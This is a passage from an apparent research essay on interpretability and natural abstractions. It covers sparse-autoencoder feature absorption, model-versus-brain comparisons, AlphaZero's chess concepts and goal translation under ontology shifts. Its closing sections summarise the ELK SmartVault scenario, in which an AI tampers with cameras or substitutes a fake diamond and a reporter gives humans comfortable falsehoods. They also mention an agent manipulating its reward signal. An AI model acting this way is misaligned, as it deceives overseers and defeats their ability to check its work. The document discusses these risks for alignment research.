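- With one entry for *s* and one for the combined direction (*s* + *t*)/√2, "short" activates only the second, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

The second dictionary gets a lower penalty, whether training penalizes total strength or the number of active entries. The encoder can easily produce it. If the first entry detects the pattern *s* − *t*, it has strength 1 on other S-words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The network still marks "short" as starting with S, so the gap exists only in the interpreter's description.

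Absorption can occur only when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Many everyday concepts are related this way. For example, every oak is a tree and every poodle is a dog. A label like "tree" may therefore acquire exceptions as the dictionary grows and has room for entries about particular kinds of tree.

Suppose a small dictionary for the numbers 0 to 11 has an entry for the lower half, 0–5. A larger dictionary might split that entry into one for 0–2 and one for 3–5, or it might keep the general entry but add one for 4, so that the general entry no longer covers 4.

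| What the interpreter reads | Shared with halves | Of the 36 old distinctions, kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both entries after splitting | 1 bit | 36 | refined |
| The general entry after absorption | 0.65 bit | 30 | overlapping |
| The general entry and the entry for 4 | 1 bit | 36 | refined |

Splitting is a refinement because the pieces together determine the old concept. Absorption is not a refinement if the interpreter relies on the entry that still has the old label, because that entry no longer distinguishes 4 from any of the six numbers in the upper half. The last row shows that the dictionary as a whole still contains this information. But to recover it, the interpreter has to know that an entry labelled "4" or "short" also belongs to the general concept, which the label doesn't indicate.

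### Whether there is a right dictionary

If natural abstractions form a discrete set, a large enough dictionary might list the ones a network uses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A canonical list would have to be complete, and its entries would have to be atomic, meaning that none is made up of others.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether dictionaries were complete by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar entries in the smaller dictionary. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so they held information that the smaller dictionary had missed. To test whether entries were atomic, the paper trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary. This often broke entries into meaningful parts,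 such as an entry for Einstein into entries for scientists, Germany and famous people.

So a small dictionary leaves things out, and a large one contains combinations. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to look for other methods or choose the dictionary size that suits their task. A defender of natural abstractions could accept this but say that scientist, Germany and fame are the natural units, and that the Einstein entry exists only because the training rule rewards having few active entries. That is a fair reply, but it means an entry's presence in a dictionary isn't enough to show that a concept is natural.

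Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same activity, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. With about 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders that penalize the total strength of the entries were more stable than those that allow only the *k* strongest entries.

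This comparison matches entries one to one, so it doesn't show that the dictionaries contain different information. Two complete descriptions can divide the same information differently, as with the two observers of a random walk in Eisenstat's work on condensation. But a researcher who wants to compare networks still needs to know first how well two dictionaries for the same network match. If they share only 30% of their features, a 30% match between a small network and a large one would be no evidence that the networks differ.

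### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named after the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. They train dictionaries of several sizes at once, each consisting of the first entries of the next. If *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* entries alone, training reduces the sum

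‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖² over all the chosen sizes *m*,

subject to the usual pressure to keep few entries active. The early entries have to do a good job without any help from the later ones.

In the example with "short", suppose the smallest dictionary has room for the general entry but not for the specific one. If the general entry is inactive on "short", the small dictionary misses both *s* and *t*, for a squared error of 2. If it activates, only *t* is missing and the error is 1. The larger dictionary can then add an entry for *t* alone and reconstruct the word perfectly. Absorption still reduces total strength by about 0.59, but it now adds 1 to the small dictionary's reconstruction error, so training avoids it unless the penalty on strength is high.

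Bussmann and colleagues trained nested dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and on a small model trained on children's stories. Compared with ordinary dictionaries, the nested ones showed less absorption, and their entries were better for detecting chosen concepts and for removing those concepts from the model. Reconstruction was slightly worse. Compression theory gives a reason to expect such a loss, like the one that occurred when an observer kept its old split at 1/2 while adding a third state.

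Nested dictionaries lose only a little accuracy, which is mildly encouraging for natural abstractions because it means that general concepts can stay in place while finer ones join them. But the training rule imposes the nesting, so the survival of general entries shows only that such a description is possible and fairly accurate. Researchers still have to show that the network uses those concepts. Nesting within one network also doesn't guarantee that a smaller network's concepts are nested within those of a larger one.

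### Before reusing a label on a larger model

Before applying the label "tree" from a feature in a small model to a feature in a larger one, a researcher should retest it on new data that includes many kinds of tree and many things that merely resemble trees. A single average can hide absorption, because the errors are concentrated in a few specific cases. If oaks make up 1% of the trees and the feature always misses them, a random sample of 100 trees has a 37% chance of containing no oaks, and a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance. Testing each kind of tree separately avoids this problem. If the researcher used a linear map to carry the feature across, the text used to fit the map should also include trees, because otherwise a failed test may only reflect a gap in the map.

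Next, the researcher should add or remove the feature and check whether the model's treatment of trees changes as the label implies. The researcher should also try a random direction of the same strength as a control, and test the intervention on unrelated text to measure what else it disturbs. This step is needed because a concept can be detected accurately at a layer where steering does not work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a trained probe identified concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer examined, but steering at the early layers had no effect. In the Pythia family, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in the model with 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 in the one with 6.9 billion.

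If the feature comes from a dictionary, the researcher should also repeat the search with smaller and larger dictionaries and with more than one random seed. When a "tree" feature splits into "oak", "pine" and "palm", adding these features together should restore the original concept. When a general "tree" feature remains but stops responding to oaks, the researcher should find the feature that now responds to them and include it. If a feature appears at only one dictionary size or under only one seed, the researcher should treat it as specific to that dictionary until an intervention shows that the network depends on it.

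## Comparisons with people: do concepts become more or less human as capability grows

A label such as "tree" names a human concept, so it can fit a feature in a larger model only if that model still divides up the world somewhat as people do. Researchers have compared networks with people's judgements, reading times and brain activity. More capable networks match people more closely in some of these comparisons and less closely in others.

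### A curve that rises and then falls

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has conjectured that as models grow more capable, their concepts can become more human at some stages and less human at others. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he stressed was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. He presented it as a graph of how easily people can interpret a model against how strong the model is.

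| Strength of the model | What its concepts are like | What a comparison with people should find |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple, such as linear regression | Few and easy to read | Little to compare |
| Weak network | Confused, because it lacks the capacity to express the concepts it needs | A poor match |
| Stronger, up to about human level | Increasingly crisp | A match that improves with strength |
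| Beyond human level | "still crisp but now quite alien" | A match that gets worse, though the features stay clear-cut |

Olah's evidence for the rising part was that stronger image networks had clearer concepts. For example, InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older, weaker AlexNet. The final fall was a guess, and Hubinger suspected that it would only reflect the limits of a human overseer. He thought an overseer with AI assistance might still understand stronger models.

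A network that becomes harder to interpret might have refined human concepts or replaced them, as the observer in the grid world replaced rows with columns. Only replacement would be evidence against the claim that stronger observers keep the abstractions of weaker ones.

### Ratings of words

The clearest recent evidence that concepts become more human as capability grows comes from word meanings. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked 20 people and five language models to rate 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs from eight spoken stories. They rated each word on ten properties, including space, time, emotion and animacy. The study ranked the models, from weakest to strongest, as GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

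Higher-ranked models' ratings matched people's ratings better on eight of the ten properties. On the other two, emotion and animacy, the improvement was not statistically significant. The models also related the properties to one another somewhat differently than people did. Animacy stood apart from the other properties in the models' ratings, while space stood out most in people's.

Hong and colleagues then tested how well the ratings could explain the way listeners' brain activity followed a storyteller's. They recorded the storyteller with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, and later recorded 22 people listening to the same stories. Human ratings and all five sets of model ratings did about equally well. The higher a model ranked, the less its ratings explained beyond what human ratings already explained, again for eight of the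 ten properties. This time the exceptions were emotion and causality, and the overlap was lowest for emotion.

Hong and colleagues suggest that emotion and animacy depend on bodily and social experience, which a model can't get directly from text. If so, the models are limited by their input rather than their capacity, so making them larger would not remove the limit.

The evidence for the trend is weaker than the significance tests make it look. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so the ranking relies on outside estimates, and Hong and colleagues treat it only as a rough order of capability. Their tests on the ratings use 100 data points, one for each pair of a model and a rater, but these come from only five models. For the overall structure of the ratings, they report differences only between GPT-3.5 and the other four models. This shows that GPT-3.5 was less human-like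 than its successors, but not that likeness to people keeps rising with capability.

The models also had to answer in human terms. A model trained on a lot of text about people may be able to predict how they would rate "funeral" for emotion even if it uses quite different concepts in its own processing. Ratings that match people's therefore show that the model can produce the human concept, which is what refinement requires, but not whether it also has alien concepts.

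### Language models and brain scans

Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity with human brain activity. They present the same text to the model and to people, fit a linear map from the model's activity to the brain's, and test how well the map predicts brain activity for new text. Because the test only predicts the brain from the model, a model can score well even if it also represents things the brain doesn't.

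In early studies, larger language models were better at predicting brain activity. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) found that larger models predicted fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain, 15% better than smaller ones. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) found the same trend across 28 models. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and concluded that models' similarity to the brain tends to rise with their size and performance, as the Platonic representation hypothesis would predict.

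One study in that review challenges the conclusion. In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) point out that larger models represent each word with more numbers, which gives the linear map more predictors. Even an untrained network with random weights can help predict brain activity, because its internal activity still depends on the words it has just received.

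Lin and colleagues tested how well models predicted two sets of brain scans and three sets of reading times. Among 25 trained models, larger ones did significantly better on three of the five datasets. They then compared trained Pythia models with untrained copies of the same size. Larger untrained copies also predicted the data better than smaller ones, at every depth tested in four datasets and at one depth in the fifth.

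Suppose a small trained model scores 0.20 and its untrained copy scores 0.10, while a large trained model scores 0.25 and its untrained copy scores 0.23. The large model predicts better, but training added only 0.02 to its score, compared with 0.10 for the small one. Lin and colleagues found this kind of pattern, with the contribution of training shrinking significantly as size grew in 14 of 20 comparisons across five datasets and four depths in the network. In three datasets, including both sets of brain scans, the contribution fell to zero.

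They conclude that there may be a substantial mismatch between language models and human sentence processing, and that it gets worse with size. The evidence doesn't quite support this. The trained models' scores generally rose or held steady with size, while the part of the score that we can credit to training shrank, so the result doesn't show that larger models lose information about the human data. Equal scores can also come from different information. In one set of brain scans, a sentence's length and position in the passage were enough for a correlation of 0.149, so a random network can score fairly well without representing any meaning.

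The study does undermine the simplest argument for a rise, that bigger models predict brains better. Some other studies also find little gain from size. Lin and colleagues cite a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) that selected the same number of units from every model and found no trend in either direction. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found no systematic improvement between about 7 and 14 billion parameters in six models. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion parameters match larger ones. Together, these results suggest a plateau, with no clear sign yet of the fall that Olah expects.

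### Vision networks that get better at the task and worse as models of the brain

In vision, there is evidence that models become less human-like as they become more capable. About a decade ago, image networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain involved in object recognition. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reported that this relationship had reversed. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found a similar reversal in three comparisons.

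The first used a public benchmark of recordings from monkeys' neurons. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, predicted the neurons' responses better up to about 70% accuracy and worse beyond that. At about 70%, the best networks explained about half the variation in the responses.

Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on another set of monkey recordings. Of these networks, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' activity only as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

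They also asked participants to mark the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. The most human-like network accounted for about half the variation in people's markings. More accurate networks matched people's markings less closely, and often relied on backgrounds, textures or even watermarks.

This rise and fall looks like Olah's curve, but a watermark is a clue that helps with photographs from the internet, not an advanced concept beyond human understanding. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the same parts of a picture as people do, the networks also became better at predicting how the monkeys' neurons responded. The divergence therefore seems to come at least partly from what ordinary training rewards, and it is not an inevitable result of greater ability.

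A lower score also doesn't prove that a network has lost the information in the neurons. The benchmark reduces each network's activity to fewer dimensions before fitting the linear map. If most of a more accurate network's activity represents other things, this reduction could discard information that the network still has.

Results from human brain scans are more favourable. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 594 vision models with human brain recordings and found a correlation of 0.53 between ImageNet accuracy and similarity to the brain. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) also found that better models were more similar to the human visual cortex.

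These results don't necessarily conflict with a fall in likeness to the brain among the best networks. A correlation across hundreds of models can be positive even if likeness declines at the top, because the rise among weaker models can outweigh that decline. The recordings also differ, since an electrode in a monkey's brain picks up individual neurons or small groups of them, while each point in an fMRI scan averages over a vast number. Networks might keep matching the brain's coarse patterns after they stop matching its fine ones, much as vision and language models share coarse structure more than fine structure.

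### Reading times

People take longer to read words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that a language model gives the word in its context. If a model's probabilities are similar to a reader's expectations, its surprisal should predict how long the reader spends on each word.

Among earlier language models, those that predicted the next word better also predicted people's reading times better. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported the opposite for larger models of the kind now in use. Larger models gave lower surprisal to nouns, verbs and other content words, which accounted for most of their worse fit to reading times. Oh and colleagues later traced the effect to rare words, which large models predict far better than people can.

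Suppose a story mentions a little-known town. A small model might give the town's name a probability of 1 in 1,000, or about 10 bits of surprisal, while a large model trained on text about the region gives it 1 in 8, or 3 bits. Most readers will slow down as much as 10 bits would predict, so the large model underestimates their reading time. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026) describes this underestimate for names, and also describes larger models overestimating reading times for words such as "the" and "of".

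Later work has strengthened the finding. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rejects the explanation that the test passages were in the models' training data. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the effect from reading times to brain scans. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the models that best predict reading time behave like *n*-gram models, which use only the last few words.

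Large models' predictions are thus becoming less like people's, but this is weak evidence about the models' concepts, because their greater knowledge is enough to explain the mismatch. A person who had read as much as a large model would also find the town's name more predictable, without needing a different concept of a town.

There is also some evidence that large models retain human-like expectations internally. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) took next-word predictions from the middle layers of models. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, surprisal from these layers fits human data better than surprisal from the final layer. A large model may therefore form predictions similar to a human reader's before it reaches more accurate ones.

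### Whether people and models compress the world alike

Compression theory suggests that if human categories are good short summaries, a model under pressure to compress might arrive at the same ones. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 40 language models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s.

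For each model, they clustered the items by the model's internal representations and compared the clusters with the human categories. They measured agreement with a version of mutual information that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models 100 times its size, so architecture evidently mattered more than size.

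Agreement was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether models placed "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin" was. For most models built to generate text, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.15, compared with 0.38 for BERT. These figures come from the models' input layers, before any processing, but the correlations were even weaker in the layers that best separated the categories.

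Shani and colleagues then gave each set of categories a score for how well it trades brevity against detail:

score = *I*(item; category) + average squared distance of items from the centre of their category.

A lower score is better. The first term measures how much information a category gives about which item it contains, and the second measures how spread out the category is in the model's representation. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning and support flexible reasoning.

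However, the comparison strongly favours the models because it measures distance in each model's own representation. The clusters come from *k*-means, which looks for groups with the smallest possible squared distances. Suppose a model places a robin at 0 on a line, a bat at 1, a penguin at 5 and a seal at 6. Both pairings below give 1 bit of information.

| Categories | Average squared distance | Score |
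|---|---|---|
| Human: robin and penguin, bat and seal | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| *k*-means: robin and bat, penguin and seal | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The human categories score worse than the model's because the model arranges animals by something other than biological class. They might score better than the model's if the distances came from human judgements of similarity. The scores therefore confirm that models and people group things differently, but they don't show that people are worse at compression or give up efficiency for meaning.

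The results on categories don't necessarily contradict Hong and colleagues' finding that stronger models were more human-like, because Hong and colleagues asked models for ratings, while Shani and colleagues measured how models arrange words internally. A large model can rate penguins as atypical birds without storing that fact as a distance between two words. Its human-like ratings are evidence that the concept can be recovered from the model, and the distances are evidence of how prominent the concept is.

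Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through training. Its agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly. The layer with the best agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd during training. As with the circuits in Pythia, the broad function persisted while its location in the model changed.

### Brain scans and ratings are coarse observers too

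All these comparisons rely on measurements that miss most of what goes on in a person's mind. In Hong and colleagues' stories, the speaker said about 2.6 words per second, so an fMRI scanner that takes a reading every two seconds gets one reading for about every five words. A reading time gives only one number for a person's response to a word. Ratings on ten scales, nine with seven points and one with thirteen, give at most about 29 bits per word from each person, and nothing about properties outside those scales.

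Some of these measures may already have reached their limit. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared many vision models with scans of people watching short videos. With a linear map, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as other people's brain activity did, and sometimes better. Models of quite different kinds received practically the same score, so the measure can't distinguish among them. Nor does a score above the human comparison show that a model sees more like a human than people do.

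Comparing networks with brain scans can show that a human concept has become harder to find in a network, but it can miss other changes. If a network refines a human concept in ways too fine for the scanner to detect, its score will not change. The comparison also can't identify a concept that people lack, because a linear map to the brain leaves it out.

### Chess as a superhuman case

Chess allows a better test, because researchers can study a system far stronger than any person and check its concepts against the results of play. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself.

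*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network at different points in training. The probes accurately predicted many of these concepts from the network's internal activity, and many became predictable around when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly.

Human-like concepts in AlphaZero are better evidence for natural abstractions than human-like concepts in a language model would be. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have copied our concepts. AlphaZero never saw a human game and wasn't rewarded for human-like play, though it played the same game as people. But McGrath and colleagues chose which concepts to look for and relied on probes, so the study shows only that many human concepts are still present in AlphaZero at superhuman strength, not how much they influence its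 decisions.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They extracted candidate concepts from its network, selected chess positions that illustrate each one, and used these positions to teach four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge about chess that people lack but can learn.

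With four players, the result is only suggestive. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. A player could also learn to find better moves in positions of that kind without having the same concept as AlphaZero.

Even so, the study separates concepts that are alien because nobody has thought of them yet from those that are alien because no human could learn them. The new chess concepts seem to have been alien only in the first sense, which fits the claim that a general-purpose mind can learn any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant. But the learners were among the world's best players and already had nearly all the surrounding concepts, so a beginner might have learned nothing from the same positions.

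The method also favours concepts that people can learn. Schut and colleagues searched only for concepts that correspond to a direction with few components in the network's activity, and a concept too complicated for people might well not have that form. If AlphaZero has such complicated concepts, the search would probably have missed them, so we can't infer from the grandmasters' success how common they are.

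## Agents whose concepts change: what happens to their goals

AlphaZero's goal of winning at chess doesn't depend on which concepts it forms, because the rules define a win. Most goals that people care about have no such fixed definition. An agent told to protect trees can only follow the instruction using the variables that represent trees in its model of the world. An *ontology shift* is a change in the basic variables the agent uses to describe the world. If the variables for trees disappear in such a shift, the goal may no longer define any states as good or bad.

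*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects and may not appear at all, so it has to reinterpret its goal before it can plan.

Most learning does not cause this problem. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes learning that a particular thing exists, such as a dog called Fido, from ceasing to believe in a whole class of things or changing one's view of what they basically are. An agent that looks after people can easily take account of one more person, but if it stopped believing that people exist, its instructions would no longer refer to anything.

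One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, maximises the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc objects that people want changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

### Translating a utility function between two models

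Instead, de Blanc translates the goal. The agent has an old model, for which its programmers wrote a utility function U, and a new model that it considers more accurate. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state, and the current state determines the probability of each sensor reading.

The translation is a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state. The utility of a new state is then the average

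U′(new) = Σ φ(old | new) U(old),

where the sum runs over the old states.

To find φ, de Blanc uses only the structure of the two models. He also looks for a second map from old states to new ones, and tests the pair as follows:

1. Translate a new state into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict the effect of an action.
3. Translate the prediction back into the new model.

For every action, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence and adds up the divergences. The search for the pair of maps with the smallest total starts from a random pair and improves it in small steps.

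In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the search.

| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Translated utility | Chance of returning to the same cell after translation to the old model and back |
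|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 71.5% |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 27.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 71.5% |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 100% |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc observes that the initial information is nearly recoverable after a round trip. This is true for the ends, which the sensors identify, but the middle cell returns to itself only 27.6% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five cells. If the agent had valued the left half of the corridor, the middle cell would have a utility of about 0.5, because the old goal doesn't specify which half it belongs to.

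De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models of this kind, takes too much computation for large ones, and can get stuck on a translation that isn't the best. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, so it applies when an agent adopts a new theory of the same signal, but not when its sensors become more precise.

Relying on structure alone could also reverse the agent's goal without registering any error. Suppose the agent values the happiness of a distant person whom it can neither observe nor affect, and both models treat "happy" and "unhappy" symmetrically. A translation that swaps the two predicts equally well, so it gets the same score as the correct one.

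### A goal about rows

In the 4-by-5 grid world, the best summary switches from rows to columns when an observer's signals increase from four to five. Suppose an agent tracks rows, and its designers give it the goal of being in row 1, worth 1 point there and 0 points elsewhere. Further training on other tasks then moves the agent to five signals, which it uses for columns. Each column contains four equally likely cells, and one of them is in row 1, so

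P(row 1 | column) = 1/4

for all five columns. The expected utility is 1/4 whichever signal the agent receives, and its summary can no longer tell success from failure.

Whether the agent tracks rows or columns affects what it can achieve. Suppose it has one chance to jump to a random cell. If it tracks rows, it can stay put when it is in row 1 and jump otherwise, so it ends up in row 1 with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4, or about 44%. If it tracks columns, it has a 25% chance of ending up in row 1 whatever it does.

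Unlike the agent with the quantum model, this one still has a well-defined goal, because row 1 still exists. An agent that chose its summary to serve the row goal would never have made the switch. The danger is that something else, such as training on other tasks, will shape the summary.

If the new summary refines the old one, the goal carries over exactly, because each new block lies inside a single old block and gets that old block's utility. For example, an agent that can identify every cell gives 1 point to the five cells in row 1 and 0 to the other fifteen. The three cases are easy to compare in an example with the numbers 0 to 11, where the agent wants the number to be in the lower half.

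| New summary | Utility of each block | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters | 1, 1, 0, 0 | carries over exactly |
| Thirds | 1, ½, 0 | unclear for 4–7 |
| Odd/even | ½, ½ | lost |

The values of ½ in this table are averages, and the agent's own actions can make them wrong. If an agent that tracks thirds turns every 4 and 5 into a 7, the middle block contains only high numbers, but the agent still values it at ½. An agent that tracks quarters avoids this problem, because a number in the first or second quarter is always low, however often each number comes up. An agent that changes its world a lot therefore needs the new summary to determine the old one, at least for every distinction that matters to its goal.

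### The pointers problem

Human goals also depend on variables that a stronger system may not share. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In other worlds, the pictures include news broadcasts about mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low, so the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

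Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee all the consequences and some actions may not fit their model of the world. Genetic engineering, for example, wouldn't have fit a premodern thinker's model.

Wentworth's explanation is that human values are functions of latents in a person's model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than of what the person sees and hears. People also care about the true values of these latents, not their own estimates. For example, they want strangers to be happy, not just to look happy. But the latents may not correspond to anything outside the model. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

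An AI that wants to help a person may make wrong predictions if it uses the person's model, but if it uses a better model of its own, the variables that the person cares about may not be defined in it. Watching what people do doesn't fully resolve this, because the AI can't learn from their choices how much they value things that those choices can't affect.

Wentworth doesn't think every concept is like "ghost". Even an alien with a very different model could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one tree gives information about others. This is an informal version of the redundancy condition for natural latents. The later translation theorem also covers trees better than ghosts. It assumes that two observers make the same predictions, and someone who believes in ghosts presumably makes some different predictions from someone who doesn't.

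### A reporter that may tell people what they would believe anyway

Even if a translation exists, training may not find it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of the sequences that look good on video replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

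If the AI correctly predicts the video from a camera it is going to tamper with, its internal variables must reflect the tampering. The owners therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, to read those variables and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault.
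- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

People can give reliable training answers only in situations they understand, and the two reporters agree in those situations. The reporters disagree when the video would fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters most. If people make mistakes in the training answers, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

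A more capable predictor can make the problem worse. The translator has to grow as the predictor's variables move further from ours, for example from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but its size depends only on that model, so it may eventually be the simpler of the two. A penalty on complexity would then favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues see more hope in a penalty on computation, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. They couldn't rule out that this penalty would succeed with a well-chosen set of training questions.

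The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes mapping between an AI's model and a human's as the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy differences that can't be described as higher or lower levels of the same picture. They use examples involving new theories of physics because these are simple, but they don't expect the actual mismatch to look like that. They were unsure whether the mismatch made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

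The argument is about worst cases by design, so it shows that training could produce a human simulator but not how likely that is. The experiments that carried concepts between language models are more encouraging, since a linear map was often enough. But the researchers could check each transferred concept against known answers, and the SmartVault's owners can't do that when the video would fool them.

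### Whether a far stronger system would keep human concepts

Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who warns about superhuman AI, disagree about how much an AI's concepts will differ from human ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth suggests that this question accounts for most of their differences. He quotes Yudkowsky's claim that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and takes him to reject the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this. In that case, Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable, because instruction-following, correction and interpretability all depend on translating human concepts into the AI's.

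Yudkowsky replied in the discussion below the post with a less sweeping view than the one Wentworth attributed to him. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a distinct concept of electrons. He expects less agreement between humans and AIs about concepts that concern possible actions, and least about *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. In his example, an AI with nothing like human effort might have no general notion of "easy to understand", and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He considers human values and *corrigibility* (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective. If he is right, the concepts that matter most for safety are among the least likely to survive changes in an AI's concepts.

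This is a strong argument because it explains why agreement about gases and trees tells us little about agreement on values. Wentworth replied a year and a half later in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He agrees that an AI won't apply "easy to understand" to itself as a person would. But he argues that what people find easy is a fact about the AI's surroundings, and that any mind that has to predict people may find the concept useful, though he isn't confident of this. Another participant extends the point to values, arguing that because people pursue goals, an efficient model of human behaviour should represent those goals fairly explicitly, but sees little reason to expect the AI to adopt them.

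This reply gives some reason to think that certain human values, like natural latents, can be inferred from separate parts of the world. Someone who studies what one group of people finds painful can predict a lot about what another group finds painful. But the argument doesn't show that people's considered values, as opposed to their everyday wants, are consistent enough to be inferred this way.

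Playing devil's advocate, Wentworth also gives an example that supports Yudkowsky's view. Suppose an AI models everything as quantum fields. It could predict exactly what people will say and do without using any human concept. In an exam, it could simulate the grader instead of interpreting the questions. Its summary refines ours, since the fields determine everything we describe as people or companies. But like the program that stores an action for every pixel, the summary contains nothing that corresponds to a person or a company as a unit.

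One reader asked why this would matter if the system could answer questions as well as one that used our concepts. Another participant replied that the system may do well only while people are there to react. When nobody is present, it has to work out what a person would have approved of, and it may rely on physical patterns that matched people's approval during training but are unrelated to it elsewhere.

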